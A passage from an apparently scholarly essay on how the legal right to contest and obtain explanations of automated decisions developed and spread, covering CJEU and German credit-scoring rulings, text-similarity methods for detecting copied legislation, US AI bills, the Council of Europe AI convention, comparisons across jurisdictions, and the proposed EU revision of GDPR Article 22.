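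The CJEU required less detail than the expert but more than the company had been willing to provide. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and why it produced the result. The company must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation satisfies this duty, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from it. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had shown her.

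Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the software would have approved her loan if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can check her address history and dispute the date if it is wrong. A list of several hundred model weights would be less useful to her, even though it would disclose more. The Court thought that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough for a credit profile, but left the decision to the Austrian judges.

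When an explanation might reveal a trade secret or other customers' data, the regulator or court sees the disputed information and weighs the interests. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because a legislature cannot settle the balance in advance for every case.

This procedure prevents a company from deciding alone whether its claim to secrecy is valid, but CK may never see the evidence that decides her case. She would have to trust a regulator or judge to understand a scoring method that the Vienna court needed an expert to assess.

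### How national courts responded

CJEU rulings are binding, but member states haven't always acted on them quickly. Within two weeks of the ruling in CK's case, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the trade body for financial services companies about the right to information on credit scoring (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). But Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, found that most German civil courts had carried on with "business as usual" and developed new arguments for their existing position.

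Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, partly corrected this in October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores, and a court in Dresden had largely sided with them. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden. But the court also said that if a score actually decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against one another. The agency can't refuse merely by calling its method a trade secret (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*).

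The German court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. If SCHUFA sends a score and the business refuses the contract soon afterwards, courts presume that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. It addresses the main practical weakness of the CJEU's ruling, which is that applicants can't see how a bank reached its decision. The court named six regional appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers.

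Hubrig's main criticism is that people can get the fuller explanation only after a score has harmed them. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year can ask what data SCHUFA holds but cannot demand to know how it weighs that data. Hubrig argues that this reduces the right of access to a way of limiting damage afterwards. CK's case gives the German position some support, because the CJEU described the explanation's main purpose as enabling people to contest a decision, and there may be no decision to contest until a lender refuses. But by then the applicant may already have lost a home because of an error in the score.

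### What the published cases leave out

National courts had considered automated decisions before the CJEU did. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a 2022 review by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, covers more than 70 cases from 18 European countries, the United Kingdom and the EU's own data protection supervisor. Only 19 are court rulings, and the rest are regulators' decisions, opinions and guidance. The review includes material from before the GDPR applied, so 19 is few for a rule that the EU had required since 1995. People seem to have seldom gone to court over this right, although an exhaustive search of court files might find more rulings.

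The cases included facial recognition in schools, automated grading, job applications, welfare fraud and the management of platform workers. Authorities looked at the whole organisation, including its reporting lines and staff training, to decide whether a human had really been involved. A bank could therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a clerk signs every refusal. The review also found that other parts of the GDPR, such as the duties of fairness and transparency, had protected people where Article 22 did not apply. Studies limited to Article 22 rulings will miss those outcomes.

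Court rulings can also misrepresent how often claims succeed. Suppose 100 people challenge automated refusals and the lenders quietly reverse the 70 most obvious mistakes. The other 30 go to court, and ten of them win. The published record would show a success rate of one in three, even though 80 of the 100 got what they wanted. Rulings can also overstate success if campaign groups fund only strong cases, or if people with good claims give up because litigation costs more than the loan is worth.

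Collective complaints can make the right more effective. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) describes a case that began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group. Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the violations but is appealing the fine, which came years after the incidents of 2018 to 2022.

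Further rulings could extend the law to AI more directly. In a case about airline passenger data, the CJEU held that the directive governing that data did not allow self-learning systems to pick out suspects, because nobody might be able to explain why a program had flagged a particular traveller. That would undermine the traveller's right to an effective remedy. Privacy Laws & Business (2025) also described two questions then pending before the CJEU. A Bulgarian court had asked whether the AI Act's right to an explanation covers automatically generated phone bills, and the other question, from Poland, concerned software that assigns judges to cases. Two of the article's authors had represented Dun & Bradstreet against CK, so it may give a company's view of the law.

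### Citations and influence outside the EU

Researchers can count how often courts cite foreign rulings, but a citation does not prove influence. A judge may cite a European case only to make a conclusion already reached look more respectable. Courts also cite rulings they decline to follow, as a Colombian court did with *Google Spain*. Other judges may borrow a foreign court's reasoning without citing it, especially where relying on foreign law is politically unpopular.

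Better evidence would come from a court that changed its position after considering a foreign ruling and explained why. A researcher could also compare courts that received similar claims before and after the ruling. Neither method fully solves the problem, because lawyers decide which foreign cases to put before a judge, and people may bring new claims because they read about a victory abroad.

There is no clear example yet of a court outside the EU citing either ruling on automated decisions. Lawyers elsewhere have noticed them. Michalsons, a South African law firm, summarised OQ's case, and CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explained CK's case to Swiss readers. A judge may have cited one of the rulings in an unpublished decision or in a language that few researchers in the field read. Still, courts in Colombia and Japan were dealing with the right to be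 forgotten within two years of *Google Spain*, whereas three years have passed since the ruling in OQ's case.

The difference may reflect the kind of claim. Almost anyone with an embarrassing search result could bring a case like *Google Spain*, and judges could decide it under a general right to privacy. A court can follow the reasoning in OQ's case only if it has a law on automated decisions to apply and a claimant who knows that software was responsible. As more countries copy Article 22, more judges will be able to apply the CJEU's interpretation of it, so the rulings could gain influence abroad even if hardly any foreign court has used them so far.

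## Comparisons of legal texts: model laws and copied clauses

Judges often name the foreign rulings they rely on, but statutes rarely name their foreign sources, so researchers look for copying in the wording. Two drafters are unlikely to choose the same twenty words in a row by chance, and a computer can search thousands of texts for such matches.

### How researchers measure copying

The usual method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of a few words. With three-word sequences, "users have a right to" becomes "users have a", "have a right" and "a right to". The simplest score for comparing two texts is their Jaccard similarity,

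J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

where X and Y are the sets of sequences in the two texts. The numerator is the number of different sequences that both texts contain, and the denominator is the number that at least one of them contains. J is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Many studies report the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, so that a low number means close texts.

Here are two machine-disclosure clauses, both invented for this example:

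- Clause A: "A provider shall inform users in a clear and conspicuous manner that they are interacting with a machine."
- Clause B: "An operator shall tell consumers in a clear and conspicuous manner that they are interacting with a chatbot."

Each clause has 18 words and therefore 16 three-word sequences. Ten of these, from "in a clear" to "interacting with a", appear in both clauses. Together, the clauses contain 22 different sequences, so J is 10/22, or 0.45.

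Suppose that part of that overlap, "in a clear and conspicuous manner", is a stock phrase that appears in hundreds of consumer laws on unrelated subjects. The four sequences inside it are then no evidence that the drafter of B had read A. Without them, six of 18 sequences match, and J falls to 0.33. Researchers can instead keep stock phrases but give them less weight, for example by weighting each phrase by log(N/n), where N is the number of laws in the collection and n is the number that contain the phrase. In a collection of 1,000 laws, a phrase found in two laws then counts about nine times as much as one found in 500.

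These scores measure wording, not legal effect. If the drafter of B had written "may" instead of "shall", operators would no longer have a duty, but J would still be 0.45 because none of the ten matching sequences includes "shall". A third invented clause, "No business may let a customer believe that software is human", would give people much the same protection as A but score zero against it.

The length of the sequences matters too. Short ones match by accident, while long ones miss passages that a drafter has lightly edited. Nawaro and Słok-Wódkowska (2024), in *Validation of automated dissimilarity in legal texts*, tried units from a few characters to long strings of words on regional trade agreements, whose negotiators often paraphrase or paste from earlier treaties. They also tried document embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, so that paraphrases get similar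 lists. Kawintiranon and Liu (2021), in *Towards Automatic Comparison of Data Privacy Documents*, used a similar approach on laws resembling the GDPR. In their preliminary test on a small set of hand-labelled examples, BERT, an early language model, did better than the alternatives. The drawback of embeddings for studies of diffusion is that two laws would also get a high similarity score if their parliaments had thought of the same rule independently. Such laws would be unlikely to share a long run of words.

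### Data protection laws

McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, used text comparison to ask whether the world is converging on EU-style rules. McNicholas is a lawyer at the firm Ropes & Gray, and Crum is at the Oxford Internet Institute. Besides Jaccard distance they used cosine distance, which treats each text as a list of counts, one for each word or phrase, and compares the directions of the two lists:

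cosine distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|).

Neither number means much by itself, so the researchers also scored pairs of laws whose history is known. The last row of the table gives the average score for data protection laws.

| Texts compared | Relationship | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies Acts of India (1956) and the UK (1948) | Copying | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Corporate governance codes of Singapore (2001) and the UK (2000) | Influence | 0.632 | 0.162 |
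| US Copyright Act (1790) and Britain's Statute of Anne (1710) | Influence | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| Italian (1988) and US rules on hearsay evidence | Influence | 0.921 | 0.710 |
| US and German tax rules on charities | None | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | Varies | 0.752 | 0.386 |

On both measures, the average pair of data protection laws is slightly closer than the first American copyright act was to its British model. Some of that closeness must come from the shared subject, since nearly every such law uses terms like "personal data". The method can also largely miss borrowing when drafters write a borrowed idea in their own language and style. Italy's hearsay rule drew on the American ones, but its Jaccard distance from them is almost the same as that between two unrelated tax provisions.

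McNicholas and Crum found that data protection laws have become more alike as more jurisdictions adopt a simplified EU-style template, and that more of these laws than ever are near-copies of another country's law. The second finding partly reflects the growing number of laws. Twenty laws make 190 pairs and 148 laws make 10,878, so the number of near-copies would grow even if new drafters copied no more than earlier ones did. The count also depends heavily on how similarity is measured, since about 14% of pairs were similar by the Jaccard threshold they chose but only 1.4% by the cosine threshold.

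Regional grouping appeared stronger than direct copying of the GDPR or the 1995 directive. For example, Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados both let organisations process personal data to administer justice or to carry out a function the law gives them. The laws of Zambia and Zimbabwe include neither ground and refer to the public interest instead. But the United Kingdom's 1998 data protection act also had a ground for the administration of justice, so the two Caribbean countries may have copied it rather than each other. That would fit Versteeg's results on legal origin.

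Laws in the same cluster can still differ on automated decisions. Zambia requires a formal risk assessment before an organisation uses automated processing with legal effects, while Zimbabwe requires no such assessment. Knowing that a country copied its region's usual text is therefore a poor guide to how its law treats these decisions.

*The European model*, by the French data protection authority (CNIL), puts more emphasis on the EU. It notes that Thailand's law includes several features specific to the GDPR, such as the right to move one's data to another service, and that a 2021 Chinese law has a clause much like the adequacy test. This is compatible with regional clusters, because CNIL lists shared ideas while McNicholas and Crum compare wording. A Caribbean drafter can adopt a good deal of European law from a neighbour's statute without reading the GDPR. If this is common, changes to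 the GDPR will reach such countries late or not at all.

McNicholas and Crum also concluded that emulation, more than learning, appears to drive many new laws. They define learning as considering another law's results, such as its costs and its effect on privacy, and emulation as copying the law without waiting to see those results. One piece of evidence is the short time between similar data protection laws. In the four most similar pairs, the second law came an average of 3.5 years after the first, compared with more than eight years for gaming compacts (agreements between US states and Native American tribes about casinos) and at least 28 years for bills of rights in countries with a shared legal origin.

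A gap of 3.5 years leaves little time to see how a law works, especially if its regulator takes a year or two to open. But four pairs are a small sample, and the second country may have learned from an older law that both laws drew on. A parliament that copied its neighbour's 2017 statute in 2020 could have relied on two decades of European experience with the 1995 directive.

Their other evidence concerns pauses, apparently periods in which few or no jurisdictions adopted anything. If legislators wait for results before adopting a law, there should be long pauses. Data protection was in a pause only 13.5% of the time, compared with 52% for systems that classify hospital patients and 76% for gaming compacts. The hospital comparison is weak because there were only 19 adoptions in what the figures imply was about 25 years. Even if adoption were random, almost half of those years would have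 had none. There were 1,169 gaming compacts, so a shortage of adoptions can't explain their figure, but a state and a tribe negotiate each compact, which isn't much like passing a statute.

The evidence against learning is stronger than the evidence for emulation. A government that rushes through a privacy law to win an adequacy decision also copies without waiting for results, but that would be competition or coercion rather than emulation. McNicholas and Crum predict that laws will converge most where economic pressure is the main reason for adopting them. The regional clusters are the best evidence here against competition or coercion, because a country trying to satisfy the EU has more reason to copy EU law than its neighbour's.

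### AI bills in the United States

American states share a language and a drafting style, and most put their bills online, so researchers can compare state bills more easily than national laws. The available studies cover bills, most of which never pass, so these studies measure copying before adoption.

In January 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, released a study it had done with Brown University. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions with three model laws. The bills were introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 of them in Congress and the rest in the states and Washington, D.C. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a campaign group, wrote one of the model laws. Workday, which sells human resources software, reportedly wrote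 and promoted another. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts conservative model legislation.

The researchers split every text into sentences and ignored those shorter than ten words. They then scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other, and treated a score of at least 80% as a match. A bill counted as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match in it.

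| Model bill | Text became public | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the similar bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress and four states |
| Workday | March 2024 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Six states |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Four states |

That makes at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the collection. Hostile press coverage and campaigning in 2024 may partly explain the fall in bills resembling Workday's, as Pham and colleagues suggest, though the 2025 figure covers less than four months. Journalists at The Record had earlier linked six state bills to Workday's text. The study largely confirmed their list, but Connecticut's bill fell below the threshold and an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had not named exceeded it.

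The method probably undercounts copying. The researchers kept only the passages around AI keywords in the 245 longest bills, which removed about three-quarters of the text on average. They also used only the latest version of each bill, so one that began as a copy and changed in committee might not match. More importantly for AI rights, a machine-disclosure rule can fit into one or two sentences, so a legislature could copy it word for word and still fall far short of the ten-sentence threshold.

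Two works compare more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025 for similarities. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), Kim, a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech, finds that legislators reintroduce their own state's failed bills in later sessions, file near-duplicates within a single session, use similar rhetoric in different states and, to a limited extent, reuse text from another state's earlier session. Kim concludes that similar texts often reflect routine or political signalling rather than direct diffusion. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that repetition within a state is common, while copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions.

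Repetition within states can mislead anyone who counts similar pairs of bills. If a New York state senator files the same bill three years in a row, the three versions will be nearly identical even though no state has influenced another.

The ACLU study found bills resembling the templates in Congress and 11 states. This is consistent with the finding that copying between states is rare, since 1.4% is a small share. The ACLU study also did not separate new bills from reintroductions, so its 12 matches for the Lawyers' Committee model may represent fewer than 12 independent decisions to use it. If a state borrowed only another state's definition of "artificial intelligence", the conference paper would count that as copying but the ACLU study would not, because one definition is seldom ten sentences long.

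The overall rate is low, but it may be higher among the bills that matter most here. Many of the 1,804 bills set up task forces or restrict deepfakes, and their sponsors had little reason to use any of the three models. The study's group on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems contains 319 bills, including most of the general rules on automated decisions. If all 25 matching bills were in that group, they would make up about 8% of it. Templates may therefore help a right to contest spread among the states, to a modest extent. Whether the bills become law depends on local politics. Kim found that bills were significantly more likely to pass if their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor.

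### Who copied whom

Four of the bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee model date from 2023, and the group released its model only in December of that year. Three more bills from 2023 resemble the Workday text, which became public the following March. Pham and colleagues do not know whether Workday had shared its draft privately with legislators or had based it partly on their bills. The draft and the bills could also both draw on an older text outside the collection. A similarity score is the same in either direction, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

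Other evidence can sometimes show which text was copied from which. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* that the Lawyers' Committee's model text explicitly served as the foundation for the AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in Congress in September 2024 and one of the 12 bills resembling that text. Dated drafts, correspondence with lobbyists and copied mistakes can also help. If a bill refers to "the assessment in section 7" but its own section 7 is about fines, and an older bill has the assessment in section 7, the direction of copying is fairly clear.

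Even when it is clear which law was copied from which, the people who copied a whole law may have cared little about any one clause. Changes to the text are better evidence of what they cared about. The AI Civil Rights Act follows its model almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the part on data security, so somebody evidently considered that part and decided against it. Similarly, if a parliament copied the GDPR but changed "solely" to "mainly" in Article 22, or added a deadline for the human review, that would be better evidence of demand for the right to contest than an exact copy.

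### Treaties and guidelines as templates

International texts are a common source of shared wording. In 1980 the OECD issued non-binding privacy guidelines that influenced data protection laws around the world. They included rights for people to see the data held about them and challenge its accuracy, but no rule on automated decisions. The following year the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature. The two groups of drafters had worked in parallel and kept in contact, so a national law from the 1980s that contains the principles the two texts share could have taken them from either.

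Later European rules on automated decisions are easier to tell apart by their wording. The 1995 directive covered decisions that evaluate a person's "creditworthiness" or performance at work, and the GDPR refers to decisions that "similarly significantly" affect someone. Convention 108+, the 2018 modernisation of Convention 108, protects people from purely automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A foreign statute with one of these phrases probably derives, directly or indirectly, from the text that used it. The choice of template also affects which rights people get. The convention's wording requires a lender to consider the applicant's views but, unlike the GDPR's, does not expressly entitle her to a human reviewer.

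Convention 108+ is still not in force. It needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's in May 2026 was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Other countries can still copy its wording. In any case, studies of constitutions disagree about whether ratifying a treaty changes domestic law.

The Council of Europe (2024) has also produced the first binding international treaty on AI, which covers both of the AI rights compared here. Article 14 requires governments to have measures that give affected people enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system, and a way to complain to the authorities. This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it includes decisions that a human makes with substantial help from software. Under Article 15, each government "shall seek to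 ensure" that people are told when they are interacting with an AI system and not a human.

Both provisions are heavily qualified. Governments must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them, and only in ways consistent with their own legal systems. The notice requirement applies "as appropriate for the context". The convention applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each government can choose how to deal with other private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to these other companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. A rejected loan applicant could therefore get much more help from the convention in one country than in another.

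This drafting makes the convention a poor model law. If a parliament copied a promise to "adopt or maintain measures" into a statute, the statute wouldn't specify what a bank has to do. The wording of the actual rule has to come from somewhere else. In the EU it comes from the AI Act, which the EU named in its declaration as the means of applying the convention to private companies. A researcher comparing texts would therefore tend to attribute to the AI Act laws that governments passed because of the convention.

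The convention's definition of an AI system is much easier to copy. Its core is that the system "infers, from the input it receives", what predictions, decisions or other outputs to produce. The AI Act uses nearly the same words, and both follow the definition the OECD revised in 2023. A legislature that uses the phrase may have taken it from any of the three, and may not want to adopt anything else from that text. If definitions are most of what American states copy from one another, international comparisons of AI laws may likewise find that the laws share a lot of wording but grant few of the same rights.

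By mid-June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. Signing doesn't oblige a government to carry out the convention, and by 9 November 2026 only the EU (in May) and Bosnia and Herzegovina (on 28 October) had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. Only Bosnia and Herzegovina counts toward those three, so at least two of the next three ratifications must come from member states. The convention will enter into force on the first day of the month that follows a three-month wait after the fifth ratification, so the earliest possible date is 1 March 2027.

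## The record so far: contesting automated decisions

Distinctive phrases let us trace the right to contest automated decisions back to a French statute of 1978. The right spread from there through two EU laws to statutes on four other continents, and legislators changed what it does at nearly every step.

### From a French ban to a European right

The French government's 1976 draft restricted automated decisions by courts and public authorities only. Parliament extended the ban to private bodies and made it stricter for judges. In the texts that Djeffal reprints, automated profiling could not be the "sole" basis of an administrative or private decision, so a bank clerk could still consult it, but it could not be a basis of a court judgment at all. Both rules covered only decisions that assessed human behaviour, so they did not apply to a program that ended a child benefit when the child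 turned sixteen.

The legislators accepted that human decisions could be wrong too. According to Djeffal, they worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", although the systems they had in mind were still a long way off.

The French act also contained a closer ancestor of the right to contest. Its Article 3 entitled people to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were held against them. In 1992 the European Parliament proposed a right "to be informed of and to challenge the information and arguments used" in automatic processing that went against the person concerned. The wording is so close to the French that it looks like a translation. The 1995 directive kept the right to know the logic, in another article, but dropped the right to challenge it.

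The European Commission's first draft of the directive, in 1990, had no exceptions to its rule on automated decisions. The final version had two, for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Under the contract exception, a lender that approved a loan had no further duty to the applicant, but one that refused needed suitable safeguards, such as letting her put her point of view. Consent was not an exception. The member states reportedly disagreed about whether to have a rule at all.

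During the GDPR negotiations, the European Parliament tried to extend the ban to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, which would have covered a bank where a clerk merely signs each refusal. The final compromise left out "predominantly" and made consent a third exception, but it also added human intervention and the right to contest a decision to the minimum safeguards. Between 1978 and 2016, the ban acquired more exceptions while people gained more ways to respond to a decision.

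### How many laws contain the right

Nobody appears to have published a current worldwide count of data protection laws with a right of this kind. The closest is Djeffal's 2020 survey of countries outside the EU that had joined Convention 108. The original convention let these countries choose their own rule.

Djeffal names 18 of them, and 15 had some rule:

- Argentina, Morocco and Senegal had bans like the original French one.
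- Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Monaco had copied the 1995 directive or stayed very close to it.
- Liechtenstein and Mauritius had matched their laws to the GDPR.
- Uruguay, Azerbaijan and Switzerland gave people a broader right to object, and Russia added procedural safeguards to such a right.
- Serbia combined the GDPR's transparency duties with its rule on automated decisions.
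- Mexico, Montenegro and Tunisia had no rule, although the footnote for Mexico cites the Mauritian statute, so that entry needs checking.

Fifteen out of 18 is probably higher than the worldwide share, because countries that join a European treaty are more likely to copy other European law. India's 2023 data protection act includes no right to contest automated decisions, although its drafters had the GDPR available as a model.

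A researcher could produce a proper count from existing databases. Greenleaf's tables list the laws, and country summaries from the law firm DLA Piper help locate the relevant clauses. The researcher would then read each law and record what triggers the right, what the company must tell people, whether a human has to review the decision and who can enforce the rule. A second person should code some of the laws independently, since "review" and "human review" are easy to confuse in translation. Reading all 172 laws would be best, but a random sample of 60 would give the share to within about ten percentage points.

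The date a country added the right matters more for tracking its spread than the date of the law that contains it. South Korea passed its general data protection law in 2011 but added a right concerning automated decisions only in 2023, so using the law's date would put the adoption 12 years too early.

### Nine versions compared

The table below compares the GDPR with eight other versions. Colorado's is the act as passed in 2024, which the state later replaced.

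| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (2016) | Solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes, if the decision rests on contract or consent | Regulator; the person, in court |
| United Kingdom (2025) | No meaningful human involvement, with a legal or similarly significant effect | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes | Regulator; the person, in court |
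| Brazil (2018) | Solely automated, affecting the person's interests | No specific duty | Criteria and procedures, on request | A review, but not necessarily by a human | Regulator; the person or a group, in court |
| China (2021) | Automated, with a major effect on the person's rights and interests | General duty of transparency | Yes, on request | Not expressly, but the person can refuse a solely automated decision | Regulators; the person; prosecutors and consumer groups |
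| South Korea (2023) | Fully automated; refusal requires a significant effect | Published criteria and procedures | Yes, on request | One possible response to a refusal | Regulator; the person, in court |
| Quebec (2021) | Exclusively automated, whatever the effect | With the decision at the latest | Reasons and main factors, on request | A chance to put one's case to someone able to review the decision | Regulator; the person, in court |
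| Kenya (2019) | Solely automated, with a legal or significant effect | In writing, after the decision | General logic, under later regulations | The person can request reconsideration or a new decision that is not solely automated | Regulator; the person, for compensation |
| California (2025) | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | Before use | Yes, on request | An opt-out, or in some cases an appeal to a human instead | Privacy agency; attorney general |
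| Colorado (2024) | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Before the decision | Main reasons for an adverse decision | Yes, on appeal, if technically feasible | Attorney general |

Colorado's trigger was the broadest in one respect, because it included decisions a person made with substantial help from software. Most of the others let a company avoid the rule by giving a human a real part in the decision. Quebec's trigger is also broad, because it applies however minor the effect, so it covers a refused store card as well as a refused mortgage.

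Notice requirements vary just as much. The rejected loan applicant would be fairly well protected in Quebec. The lender would have to tell her that the decision was automated by the time it told her the result, give her the main factors if she asked, and let her make her case to an employee who could review the decision. In California, the rules in the table might not help her at all, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law.

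Kenya probably took the general rule in its clause from the GDPR and the procedure from Britain, whose legal tradition it shares. A Kenyan company must notify the person of an automated decision in writing "as soon as reasonably practicable", and the person can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision. The GDPR has no such sequence, but the United Kingdom's data protection acts of 1998 and 2018 set it out in much the same words.

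### South Korea's right to refuse

South Korea's Article 37-2, in force since March 2024, uses the European idea of a fully automated decision but gives people a different right, to refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The company must then set the decision aside or have a person process the case again, unless it has a good reason not to. People can also ask for an explanation.

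In South Korea, automated decision-making is lawful until someone objects. The CJEU rejected that reading of Article 22 in OQ's case. A customer who never hears of the right to object gets no benefit from it. To reduce this problem, the Korean article requires companies to publish their criteria and procedures, but people still have to find and read them.

The exceptions also have nearly opposite effects. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or consent must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. In South Korea, the right to refuse disappears if the company processed the data based on consent, a legal requirement or a contract. Suppose women in Seoul and Lyon apply for loans through an app, and software rejects both after a credit check that the contract requires. The woman in Lyon can demand that a person look at her case, while the woman in Seoul can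 ask for an explanation under Article 37-2 but probably can't use that article to refuse the decision.

Since 2020, South Korea's credit information law has also let people ask how an automated system assessed their credit, submit information in their favour and request a new calculation. A study that looked only at Article 37-2 would underestimate their rights. Article 37-2 also excludes automated decisions by administrative authorities, which a separate statute covers. In 1976, by contrast, public authorities were the French government's first concern.

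South Korea probably did not add the article to win an adequacy decision, since it had already received one in December 2021. Legislators may still have wanted to keep up with Europe, or they may have been responding to the use of AI in hiring and lending at home.

### Later changes in Brazil and the United Kingdom

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to have a natural person review automated decisions. A provisional measure removed the human reviewer that December, before the law had taken effect. Congress voted to restore human review in 2019, but the president vetoed it, arguing that it would disrupt the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, and affect credit risk analysis. Brazilians kept the right to a review, but a company can use software to carry it out. If that software uses the same data and weights as the original program, the review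 will do little except catch technical faults.

The United Kingdom loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British law had followed Article 22 of the GDPR, so a company needed a contract, legal authority or explicit consent to make a significant decision by software alone. Since February 2026 it can generally rely on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, including, in most cases, its own legitimate interests. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

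The act kept the remedies. A person affected by a significant automated decision must still receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act also counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful" human involvement, which should stop a lender from avoiding the rule by having a clerk approve refusals without looking at them. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could weaken this test without a new act.

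The British change permits more automated decisions and leaves more people dependent on their right to contest them. Whether they are worse off depends on how many use that right and how carefully companies respond. The European Commission renewed the UK's adequacy decision in December 2025, so British companies kept their easy access to European data despite the looser rule.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

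In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar loosening of the GDPR. Its version of Article 22 would have listed the situations in which a company may make automated decisions, instead of starting with a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban.

The proposal kept the same three situations on the list but made the one about contracts easier to use. European regulators interpret "necessary" for a contract strictly, so a company cannot claim necessity if a less intrusive method would work. On that reading, a lender that gets 40 applications a day and has two clerks who could easily handle them doesn't need to automate the decision. Under the proposal, the availability of the clerks would not matter. A rejected applicant could still ask for one of them to review her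 case, but she would find it harder to argue that the software should not have decided it in the first place.

The first compromise text among the member states, in February 2026, appeared to drop the change. The campaign group EDRi welcomed the removal in *The Digital Omnibus* as a response to criticism from civil society and data protection authorities. But in April, the presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, circulated a second text that brought back part of the change. The explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a version of Article 22 that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. However, a recital, part of the preamble that explains how to read a law, adds that automation can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be taken another way.

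This is much the same change to the contract exception as the Commission proposed, but in a less prominent place. A recital cannot override an article, but it could still influence how the CJEU interprets "necessary", which Article 22 doesn't define. The next presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further change to the article or the recital by June. It also reports complaints from many governments that the Commission had not assessed the package's likely effects.

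The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and security incidents, but doesn't mention Article 22. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the spring compromise survived. In April and June the presidency had rejected a separate article allowing companies to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, but *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a version of it was back in the October text. A provision's status in June therefore doesn't reliably predict its status in October.

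*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreed text, while noyb's *AI* describes the AI provisions as having German support. Both could be right, since a government can oppose a package while accepting part of it. The German objections Rudl describes concerned cookies and the missing impact assessment, so the vote is not evidence of a dispute over automated decisions.

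The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament still has to settle its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and then negotiate with the Council. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* analyses, so the draft may change considerably. The current Article 22 will probably apply well into 2027, and a weaker contract exception now looks more likely than the end of the prohibition.

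### The postponed right to an explanation

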